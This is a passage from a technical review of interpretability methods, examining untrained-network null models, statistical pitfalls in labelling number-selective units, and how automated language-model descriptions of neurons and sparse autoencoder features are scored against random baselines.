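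The same applies to direction, because consecutive views overlap as the camera turns. A unit that happens to respond to a bright window will be active whenever the camera faces it. Near a wall, the wall fills much of the picture, so a unit that responds to the wall's pattern can pass as a border unit.

A null model that assigns the pictures to random positions would break the link between distance and similarity, so even a random-weight unit would easily beat it. An untrained network keeps that link and lacks only what training adds, so it is the better control for claims about learning.

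### The reviews and what the finding discredits

The journal *eLife* published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and a provisional reply. The editors called the findings important but considered the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

Two reviewers described properties of brain cells that the network units may lack. Most head-direction cells keep their preferred direction wherever the animal stands, while the network's units also varied with position. When experimenters move a visual landmark, the preferred directions of all these cells rotate together, even those that point away from the landmark. Several of the cell types also persist in the dark, where a network that processes one picture at a time would respond identically everywhere because every picture would be the same.

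Reviewers also objected to the set-up. One suspected that distinctive markings on the walls made position unusually easy to read from the pictures. Another asked about grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations and do not appear in the analysis. The same reviewer argued that fitting a regression to spatial errors turns an object-recognition network into a navigation network. Luo and colleagues replied that linear readouts are standard in neuroscience and also work on untrained networks. The objection also doesn't affect the labels, because the regression doesn't change the network's weights and isn't used to classify units.

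The third reviewer accepted the networks as a null model but pointed out that the study never compares them with brain recordings. To conclude that place cells are a by-product of vision, researchers would have to show that real cells score no higher than units in such a network. Luo and colleagues answered that anyone who announces a new cell type should first test it against this kind of null model, and that they were not proposing a model of the brain. They planned to blur the pictures to match rodent vision and to vary the room.

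The label is still accurate as a description, because a place unit in a random network is most active in one part of the room, and its origin in random wiring doesn't change that. The third reviewer noted that "place cell" describes an observation rather than a purpose. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* proposes such wiring for the brain itself, arguing that learned input connections cannot easily explain much of what rodent place cells do.

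The criteria are adequate for finding units with these activity patterns, but they cannot identify a navigation system, because units in networks without one also pass. Tests with darkness or moved landmarks might do better. The finding most weakens the inference from a unit's label to its function. In these networks, units with high spatial scores were no more useful for predicting position than random units. In the brain, the case for a function also rests on experiments that manipulate the cells directly, which the network study does not address.

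Random weights produce some kinds of selectivity more often than others. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* tested random networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found selective units for only 39. For one of these classes, a flower called gazania, the units responded more to intact pictures than to scrambled ones, so they were not responding only to local details. In Network Dissection, object detectors appeared only after thousands of training steps. An untrained network is therefore a more demanding control for some labels than for others, so researchers need to run it separately for each label.

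### Number-selective units

Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) re-examined a report by Nasr and colleagues that an object-recognition network develops such units without training on numbers. Nasr and colleagues tested the network on 336 pictures of dots and other shapes, seven for each of 16 numbers in each of three sets. The sets controlled for properties such as dot size and total area, so that a unit that responded only to the amount of white would not count as number-selective.

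The test was a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether a unit's average activation differs between groups by more than the variation within groups would explain. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect on its activation at p < 0.01, but the picture set and the interaction between number and set did not. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) passed. When Zhang and Wu gave the same network random weights, 12.8% passed.

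Zhang and Wu then increased the number of pictures. In the trained network, the share fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. They concluded that the original finding came from too small a sample.

But chance cannot explain the original 9.6%. A unit that responds to neither number nor picture set would pass the number test 1% of the time and each of the other two tests 99% of the time. Its probability of passing all three is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98%, so about 369 units would pass by chance, and nearly ten times as many did pass. This probability does not depend on the number of pictures, so if larger samples only removed units that had passed by chance, the share would level off near 1% instead of falling to zero.

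The fall probably occurs because the rule treats a non-significant result as proof that the picture set has no effect. Suppose a unit responds mainly to number, but its average activation differs by 0.15 standard deviations between two of the sets. With seven pictures per combination, that difference is 1.1 standard errors and the unit keeps its label. With 80 pictures, it is 3.8 standard errors, which exceeds the 2.6 needed for p < 0.01, so the unit loses its label although its responses are the same. The small sample made the units seem less dependent on dot size and shape than they were, while the large sample disqualifies units for very slight dependence.

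Some units do keep the label in large samples. Zhang and Wu trained a network to report the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units passed the test. About 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination. But the training pictures came from the same distribution as the test pictures. When they increased the variation in object size by 50%, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, trained networks on objects, on numbers or on both, using pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and donuts. They then applied a similar ANOVA to 16,000 test pictures. Only 0.39% of units passed in the object network, 0.19% in the combined network and 0.05% in the number network, all below the roughly 1% expected of units that respond to nothing. The number network could classify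 numbers and the object network did so poorly, even though the number network had the fewest labeled units, so the share of labeled units was a bad guide to what each network could do. Brandes and colleagues suggest that many units represent number jointly. The strictness of the rule in large samples could also explain part of the result.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared the same architecture, AlexNet, before and after training on photographs.

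| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Units labeled number-selective | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Sharpness of their tuning (selectivity index) | 0.569 | 0.948 |
| Accuracy at choosing the array with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy at choosing the higher proportion of white dots when the count of white dots misleads | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Training slightly lowered the share of units that received the label but made the tuning much sharper. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* found other differences between trained and untrained networks that the label does not capture. In an untrained network, the preferred numbers were mostly at the two ends of the range, and the units' responses were more variable than in a trained one. A preference for the largest number may only mean that activity rises with every added dot.

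The last row of the table comes from a harder task, in which the array with the higher proportion of white dots can have fewer of them, such as three out of four compared with five out of ten. The untrained network performed at chance on such pairs. In all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues examined, training moved the directions in activation space that represent number and proportion further apart and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of the two. Counting number-selective units does not detect this change, because the change is in how units respond together.

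A high score on the misleading pairs is not enough by itself, though. A network trained on pictures of random noise scored 72.5% on them, better than the network trained on photographs. On the easier pairs, where count and proportion agreed, it scored only 52.3%, compared with 78.9% for the photograph-trained network.

### Statistical significance and effect size

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a similar example from language models. It sorts tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. Between 62% and 68% of MLP neurons (those in the blocks between attention layers) differed in activity across the bands at p < 0.01, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

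Nearly all of these findings are probably real. Even if no neuron outside the labeled group differed at all, chance would account for at most 1 in 62 of the labels, or 1.6%. A correction for multiple testing would therefore remove few of them. But with a large enough sample, even a tiny difference is hard to explain by chance. For two groups of n inputs each, the difference in average activation needed for p < 0.01 is about

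2.58 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The last column of this table converts that difference into an AUC, for which chance is 50%, assuming that activations follow a normal distribution.

| Inputs in each group | Difference needed, in standard deviations | AUC at that difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0036 | 50.1% |

With a million inputs per group, a neuron could pass a significance test even if its activity barely predicts a token's frequency. Labeling it a "rare-word neuron" would then be misleading, though the difference in activity between the groups is real.

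A difference in activity also doesn't mean that the model processes rare and common words differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted a copying circuit for each frequency band and found that the circuits contained different connections. But when the researchers tested the circuits on other bands, the connections specific to one band helped there too. They found no reliable evidence of different computations, although their test could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. As a check, they applied the same procedure to small models trained to follow two different rules, and it did detect a difference. The study did not test specialization inside components, so some neurons could still have a role specific to rare or common words.

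Researchers can guard against tiny effects by requiring a minimum effect size as well as a small p-value. In the number test, they could limit how much of a unit's variation the picture set explains, instead of requiring a non-significant result, so that the rule would not become stricter as the number of pictures grows. They would still need a null model. The border score's cut-off of 0.5 is already a minimum effect size, and some units in networks with random weights exceed it.

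## Neuron and feature descriptions written by language models

Network Dissection can only pick labels from a fixed list of concepts. A language model can instead read texts that activate a neuron and write a description of what they have in common, such as "days of the week". The method suits sparse autoencoders, which have far too many features for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that writing a million descriptions costs about $200.

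### How the pipeline works

Most versions have four steps:

1. Run the network on many texts and record how active the neuron or feature is on each token.
2. Show a language model some strongly activating texts and ask it for a short description.
3. Give a judge, usually another language model, the description and some new texts, and ask it to predict where the neuron or feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

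Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL, then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

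The blog post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* gives the example of a feature from a small Pythia model that is active on the three currency symbols in "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99", with activations of 5.5, 3.7 and 4.9, and inactive on the other 11 tokens. GPT-4 described it as the dollar sign. If a judge predicts activity only on "$", the correlation between predicted and actual activations over these 14 tokens is 0.55. A judge given the description "currency symbols" could predict activity on all three, which would raise the correlation to 0.98.

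Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's descriptions with human ones and with a lookup table that predicts each token's average activation and ignores context. GPT-4 did worse than people, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title. Neither comparison estimates how well a wrong description would score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that some of the study's test texts were random, and that a search for easily described directions in one layer started from random directions. The search reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But it adjusted each direction to raise the score, so the result does not measure the score expected by chance either.

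Simulation is expensive because the judge has to predict every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper scores, two of which are now common:

| Score | What the judge decides | Scale | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token | Correlation | 0 |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in a text | Share of correct answers | 0.5 if half the texts are active |
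| Fuzzing | Whether the tokens marked in a text are ones that activate the feature | Share of correct answers | 0.5 if half the markings are right |

For a feature described as football positions, a detection judge given the text "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should answer yes. A fuzzing judge given the same text with "tight end" marked should also answer yes, but it should answer no when given a text about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

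The same description can score well on one method and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues report that a feature labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Such verbs occur in many texts, so the description does not help the judge choose between texts unless the verbs are marked. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because a simulation judge also has to predict where in the address the feature is active. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

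### How test texts and judges move the score

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested each description on five 64-token fragments from the 20 that activated the feature most and five random ones. Scores were much lower when they used only random fragments. They consider random text the better test in principle, but a random sample this small will probably contain no strong activations of a rare feature, in which case the correlation depends on weak ones.

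Mixing top and random fragments can also give a high score to a judge that only tells the two kinds apart. Suppose a direction's activation averages 6 in the top fragments and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each fragment. A judge that predicts 6 for every token of a top fragment and 1 for every token of a random fragment gets a correlation of 0.93, although it doesn't predict which tokens within a fragment have higher activations. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports this pattern for directions that stay active throughout texts full of numbers. In one layer, learned features scored no better than the layer's original axes on the mixed test. They scored better on the top fragments alone and on the random fragments alone, so the choice of test fragments affected whether learned features appeared to be an improvement.

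A feature's description also depends on which texts the describing model is given. In Paulo and colleagues' study, when the model was given only the texts that activated one feature most strongly, the description was about buffers that separate or protect things. When it was given texts from the whole range of activations, the description also included cushions, zones and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider sample hid the pattern for another feature, whose description changed from food and leftovers to a vague remark about prepositions and articles, and whose detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

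For detection and fuzzing, the score also depends on the proportion of active and silent texts. If a judge using a description recognizes 60% of active texts and wrongly picks 2% of silent ones, its accuracy is 79% when half the texts are active and 94% when a tenth are. Using equal numbers of each makes scores easier to compare, but the silent texts may still be easy to tell from the active ones. Paulo and colleagues note that random silent texts rarely contain the token that activates a feature, so the test cannot show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in some contexts.

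In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show how easily a small test misses such errors. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the judge makes a mistake only if a test text contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, a test of five random texts gives the description a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

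The third choice is the judge. Paulo and colleagues had three models judge features with the same pipeline:

| Judge | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Scores on fuzzing and detection were also 0.70 when the smallest model wrote the descriptions instead of judging them. A low score may therefore reflect a poor description, a poor judge or a feature with no simple description. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, but Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because OpenAI did not offer the necessary token probabilities for GPT-4. This means the scores in the two studies are not directly comparable.

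### How well wrong descriptions score

A wrong description can still score higher than a coin flip would, because the judge reads the texts and may find that the description fits some of them. To measure this effect, a researcher can shuffle the descriptions so that each feature gets one written for another feature, while the judge, the texts and the style of the descriptions stay the same.

Paulo and colleagues scored random descriptions as a baseline. They describe the procedure for one of their experiments, in which they shuffled descriptions across the features of each layer. The median detection score for random descriptions was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from coin flips, and the median simulation score was −0.02. The middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.45 to 0.58, a wider range than the 0.48 to 0.52 or so that coin flips would produce with 100 active and 100 silent texts.

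The wider spread makes the baseline stricter for single features. Coin flips would score 0.60 or more on 200 texts only 0.3% of the time. If the scores of random descriptions follow a normal distribution with the reported median and quartiles, about 18% of them would reach 0.60. The 95th percentile is 0.56 for coin flips and about 0.67 for random descriptions. A quarter of the real descriptions scored 0.63 or less, so more than a quarter would fall short of 0.67. Real descriptions still did far better than random ones on average, with a median of 0.74.

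Vague descriptions may account for part of the spread. One example from Paulo and colleagues, "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 on detection for its own feature, although it would also fit texts that activate many other features. Simulation can penalize such descriptions more. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, while a description about the letter "W" scored 0.55.

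In Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of neurons were hardly better than random descriptions. Their median detection score was 0.53, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, compared with 0.83 for autoencoder features.

Shuffling descriptions within a layer still gives most features an unrelated description. A harder control would swap descriptions between similar features. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbors. Neither control tests whether training produced the features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained networks and networks with random weights. In Paulo and colleagues' study, a random autoencoder scored 0.54 on detection.

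Huang and colleagues used a similar control in an audit of the GPT-2 XL descriptions. They drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and measured each one's F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of texts matching the description on which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of texts on which the neuron is active that match the description. The real descriptions had an average F1 of 0.56, and descriptions paired with random neurons averaged 0.00.

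The random baseline was higher when the test included a fitted step. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize a description's concept from the activations of one or more neurons. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60 for a neuron that matched the description and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, it was 0.73 for matching neurons and 0.69 for random ones. Evidently, 16 random neurons can recover most concepts about as well as 16 matching ones, so a score of 0.69 on this test is no evidence that the descriptions are correct.

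### From a balanced test to ordinary text

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but keeps only the eight most active on each token. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then used it to classify ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not. They ran the same test on dense models, which do not limit how many neurons can be active.

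| Model | Neurons per layer | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the difference between 0.866 and 0.605 as a 43% improvement. This ratio understates the gap because guessing scores 0.5. The corresponding values of Cohen's kappa are 0.73 and 0.21. The comparison's only baseline is random guessing. Shuffled descriptions might score somewhat above 0.5 on such similar stories, which could explain the smallest dense model's 0.565 but not the sparse model's score. The scores are also much more reliable as averages than for single neurons, since random guessing would get at least 14 of 20 texts right 6% of the time.

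The score of 0.866 comes from a test in which half the texts activate the neuron. If a smaller share of texts do, fewer than 86.6% of the texts a description picks out will activate it. For example, if one text in 1,000 activates the neuron and the judge errs on 13.4% of both active and silent texts, then 100 of every 100,000 texts are active and the judge finds about 87 of them. It also picks about 13,387 of the 99,900 silent texts. Only 87 of the 13,474 selected texts, or 0.6%, activate the neuron.

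This result depends heavily on how the errors are split between active and silent texts, which the average score does not show. All four rows below have a balanced score of 0.866.

| Active texts missed | Silent texts wrongly picked | Precision if 1 text in 1,000 is active | Precision if 1 in 10 is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 0.4% | 29% |
| 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 25.8% | 1% | 7% | 89% |
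| 26.7% | 0.1% | 42% | 99% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is a further assumption. In the sparse model, eight of 8,192 neurons are active on each token, so an average neuron is active on one token in 1,024. If activations were independent across tokens, an average neuron would be active in 22% of 256-token texts, and precision would be 65%. A neuron's activations probably cluster, because a story about a dog mentions the dog repeatedly, so the true share of texts should be lower than 22%. Paulo and colleagues report that most autoencoder features are also rare, active in less than 0.1% of their data.

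The calculation also applies an average over 100 neurons to a single neuron, and it holds only if the silent texts in the test are typical of silent texts in general. If the test underrepresents silent texts that closely resemble active ones, the real error rate could be higher.

Even a larger balanced test can leave precision very uncertain when a feature is rare. If a judge gets a perfect score on a test with 100 silent texts, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For a feature that is active in one text in 1,000, precision could then be as low as 3%. To establish a precision of at least 50% this way, a researcher would need about 3,000 silent texts with no errors.

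Huang and colleagues used a more efficient method, testing each neuron on texts that fit its description. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded how often the neuron was active. This estimates precision without assuming anything about how rare the neuron's activity is. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

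A precision of 64% is far above the 0.6% in the example, partly because Huang and colleagues checked that each phrase fitted the description, whereas in a detection test a judge that misreads the description also produces false alarms. But the audit covered only the top 0.6% of neurons by simulation score, so a typical description in that collection probably has lower precision. GPT-3.5 may also have listed the most obvious examples of each concept rather than those most common in real text.

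### Labels counted in bulk

Some researchers accept that single descriptions are unreliable and count how many neurons fall into each category. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) does this for models that were first trained to generate text from left to right and then trained further to become diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order. The paper interprets only the distribution of categories because the individual descriptions are noisy.

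Errors can cancel in such a count. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 neurons respond to numbers. If the describing model mislabels 300 of them and gives the number label to 300 of the other 9,000, the count is still 1,000, although 30% of the number labels are wrong.

Errors in the descriptions don't cancel out if the describing model overuses a category. Suppose it labels 2% of neurons "words about joy" because it finds no pattern in them. It will then label 200 of 10,000 neurons, or 2,000 of 100,000, as joy neurons even if there are none. A larger sample reduces random variation in the share of joy labels but leaves this bias at 2%.

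The most common labels in Kong and colleagues' study suggest a bias of this kind. They looked at the early layers of the text model LLaMA-2 and its diffusion version, DiffuLLaMA, on two tasks: completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to", and combining given numbers to reach a target sum.

| Task | Model | Most common label | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | LLaMA-2 | Descriptive adjectives | 2,821 |
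| Names | DiffuLLaMA | Synonyms for happiness or joy | 193 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-2 | Numerical values or quantities | 1,012 |
| Arithmetic | DiffuLLaMA | Synonyms for happiness or joy | 207 |

The example prompt for the arithmetic task contains no words for happiness, and the example prompt for the name task contains no adjectives or words for happiness. Unless the activating texts came from elsewhere, these labels cannot describe what the neurons responded to. The labels resemble the default labels that La Rosa and colleagues found in untrained image networks.

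Kong and colleagues conclude that the early layers of LLaMA-2 specialize by task, while those of the diffusion models respond to broad cues regardless of the task. The similar counts of 193 and 207 are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a describing model that assigns the same default label at a steady rate. The number label on the arithmetic task is more plausible, since the prompts contain numbers. The counts may also include the same unit several times. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the activations that each layer passes to the next, and because each layer adds to the existing values, a coordinate can behave similarly in all five layers examined.

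Comparing two models removes the bias only if the errors are the same in both. With a sensitivity s and a false positive rate f for a category, the difference between the two label shares is

difference in label shares = (b₁ − b₂) × (s − f)

where b₁ and b₂ are the true shares. The comparison then understates the difference but keeps its direction, as long as s is larger than f. If one model's neurons are harder to describe and receive the fallback label more often, f differs between the models, and a difference can appear where none exists.

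Using a different model to write the descriptions can also change the counts. Neuronpedia, a website that collects such descriptions, lists two for the same unit of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described the unit as responding to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 described it as responding to one particular basketball player and to runs of repeated numerals. A count by category could place the unit under names based on the first description and under sports based on the second.

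Researchers could estimate the fallback rate by shuffling the activations among the texts, so that there is no pattern, and counting how often the describing model still produces each label. If 12% of real neurons and 10% of shuffled ones get the joy label, and the describing model correctly labels 70% of genuine joy neurons, the estimated share of joy neurons is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or about 3%. Each model in a comparison would need its own shuffled control.

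## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and with random dictionaries

A written description can predict a feature's activity well even if the network has learned nothing. Shuffling the descriptions cannot reveal this, because it leaves the network and the autoencoder unchanged. Researchers have therefore either randomized the network before training an autoencoder on it, or kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder.

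### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The autoencoders read the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as that list has numbers, or 262,144 in the largest model, and let 32 of them be active on each token. The researchers compared five versions of every model:

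| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Initial weights | The model's own weights before training | The same |
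| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers every time a token occurs |

They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature and then tested the description by fuzzing, in which the model uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are ones that activate the feature. The score is the AUC, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlap, while the noise control stays near 0.5. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, and their gap from the trained version narrowed as models grew. Scores also fell with depth in the two smallest models, but not overall in the 1-billion-parameter model. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results, as did using dictionaries of other sizes.

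The noise control is easy to beat. It gives each token new random numbers at every occurrence, so no description of the text could predict a feature's activity. The random networks' higher scores therefore show only that their activations still depend on the tokens.

The comparison between trained and random networks is more informative, but using only 100 features per autoencoder limits its precision. An appendix to the paper shows 16 features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that is typical, two averages have to differ by about 0.03 for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation, so the study could miss a small advantage of training at any one layer.

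The description score also varied little with the autoencoder's quality. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller autoencoder that had only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the larger one, but its descriptions scored about as well.

### Why the initial weights looked different

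None of the three random versions has trained layers, but the re-randomized ones resembled the trained model more closely than the initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. The size of a layer's weights affects how much the layer adds to the residual stream relative to what is already there, and training changes that size. Re-randomizing replaces each trained matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. This destroys the pattern of the weights but keeps their size, so activations should grow from layer to layer roughly as in the trained model.

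The difference was clearest in the sum of a token's feature activations, which depends directly on scale. The paper's example features from the largest model are consistent with this explanation. In the re-randomized versions, the strongest activation was about 3 for a feature in layer 0, 46 for one in layer 12 and 130 for one in layer 24. With the initial weights, the strongest activations were between 5 and 14 for features in layers 4, 12 and 16.

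A researcher who used only the initial weights as a null model could mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning. *Borrowed Geometry* added its second random network, with standard attention scaling, for a similar reason.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for the high scores. In the first, random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose that an input x is the sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

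x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same, so an autoencoder can still recover which entries are active. In a language model, z could just record which token is present. If "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, the random layers turn it into similar activations each time, and the autoencoder can learn a separate feature for "papers".

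The second explanation is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. The researchers made artificial data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and plain noise through a small random network. Autoencoders could rebuild the original structured data with much sparser activity than the original noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that random layers produce fairly sparse outputs whatever they receive. Word vectors also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through such a network.

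Heap and colleagues leave open which process matters more in the Pythia models, but sparsity alone could not produce a high description score. The judge is given only text, so a feature's activations have to correspond to something in the text for it to score well. Random layers may make features easier to separate, but the connection to particular words has to come from the input.

The descriptions can still be accurate without being evidence of learning, as with place units in untrained image networks. A random network that turns "papers" into a consistent direction does compute something, and the label "papers" describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility.

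### Token entropy

One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activate it most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. A feature active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and the entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in the random versions, which means most features in their late layers still responded to one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy everywhere.

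This table averages the scores of the two randomly drawn features that the paper's appendix lists for each layer of the largest model. The entropies appear to be normalized, since no printed value exceeds 0.74.

| Layer | Trained: entropy | Trained: fuzzing | Random, embeddings kept: entropy | Random, embeddings kept: fuzzing | Noise control: entropy | Noise control: fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
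| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Two features per layer are far too few to compare fuzzing scores, but the entropies follow the same pattern as in the full sample. Individual features show why the fuzzing score doesn't reflect the difference between the two networks. In layer 16 of the random network, a feature that responds to the word "record" has an entropy of 0.001 and a fuzzing score of 0.97. In the same layer of the trained network, a feature for numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, has an entropy of 0.41 and a fuzzing score of 0.96.

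Fuzzing can give high scores to inaccurate descriptions of features that respond to a single token. One trained feature in layer 0 has the description "Prefixes or words starting with 'Re'", along with a claim that these relate to repetition or return. The description scored 0.96, even though the five printed examples are all names that begin with "Kre", such as "Kreikas" and "Kreber".

The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not show learning either. The trained model differed in having a group of features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. In the random networks, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions.

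An average score can hide a small group of features that only the trained network has. Suppose that every feature of a random network responds to one token and scores 0.90. In the trained network, 90% of features do the same, and the other 10% respond to broader concepts and score 0.80 because they are harder to describe. The trained network then averages 0.89, slightly less than the random one. Yet in an autoencoder with 262,144 features, about 26,000 would be broader features that the random network lacks. Heap and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to average scores and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

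Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. A feature for an arbitrary list of words has high entropy but isn't abstract. A feature that is active on "Development" only after "Economic" has an entropy of 0, although the network has to use context to compute it. One feature in layer 8 of the trained model may be of this kind, since all three of its printed examples contain "Economic Development".

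### Results that favor trained networks

Earlier work found larger differences. Heap and colleagues report that when Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random single-layer transformers, description scores separated them well. The two findings may be compatible, since the gap between trained and random Pythia models was also wider at small sizes.

Dictionary size might partly explain why the gap narrows, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The autoencoders for the smallest model have 32,768 features, too few for one per token, while those for the largest have more than five times as many features as tokens. But the small autoencoder on the 1-billion-parameter model had only 4,096 features and still received similar description scores.

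Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the input data. Any given word is rare in text, and its meanings in different contexts are usually related, so even a random network receives sparse, meaningful input. A useful chess concept such as a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single move, so a random chess model has less structure in its input to pass on.

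Retraining the autoencoder is another way to tell the networks apart. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only their random starting values. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A match that close is practically impossible by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations above zero.

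Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of features in the trained GPT-2 reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Descriptions of the random network's features could still get high detection scores.

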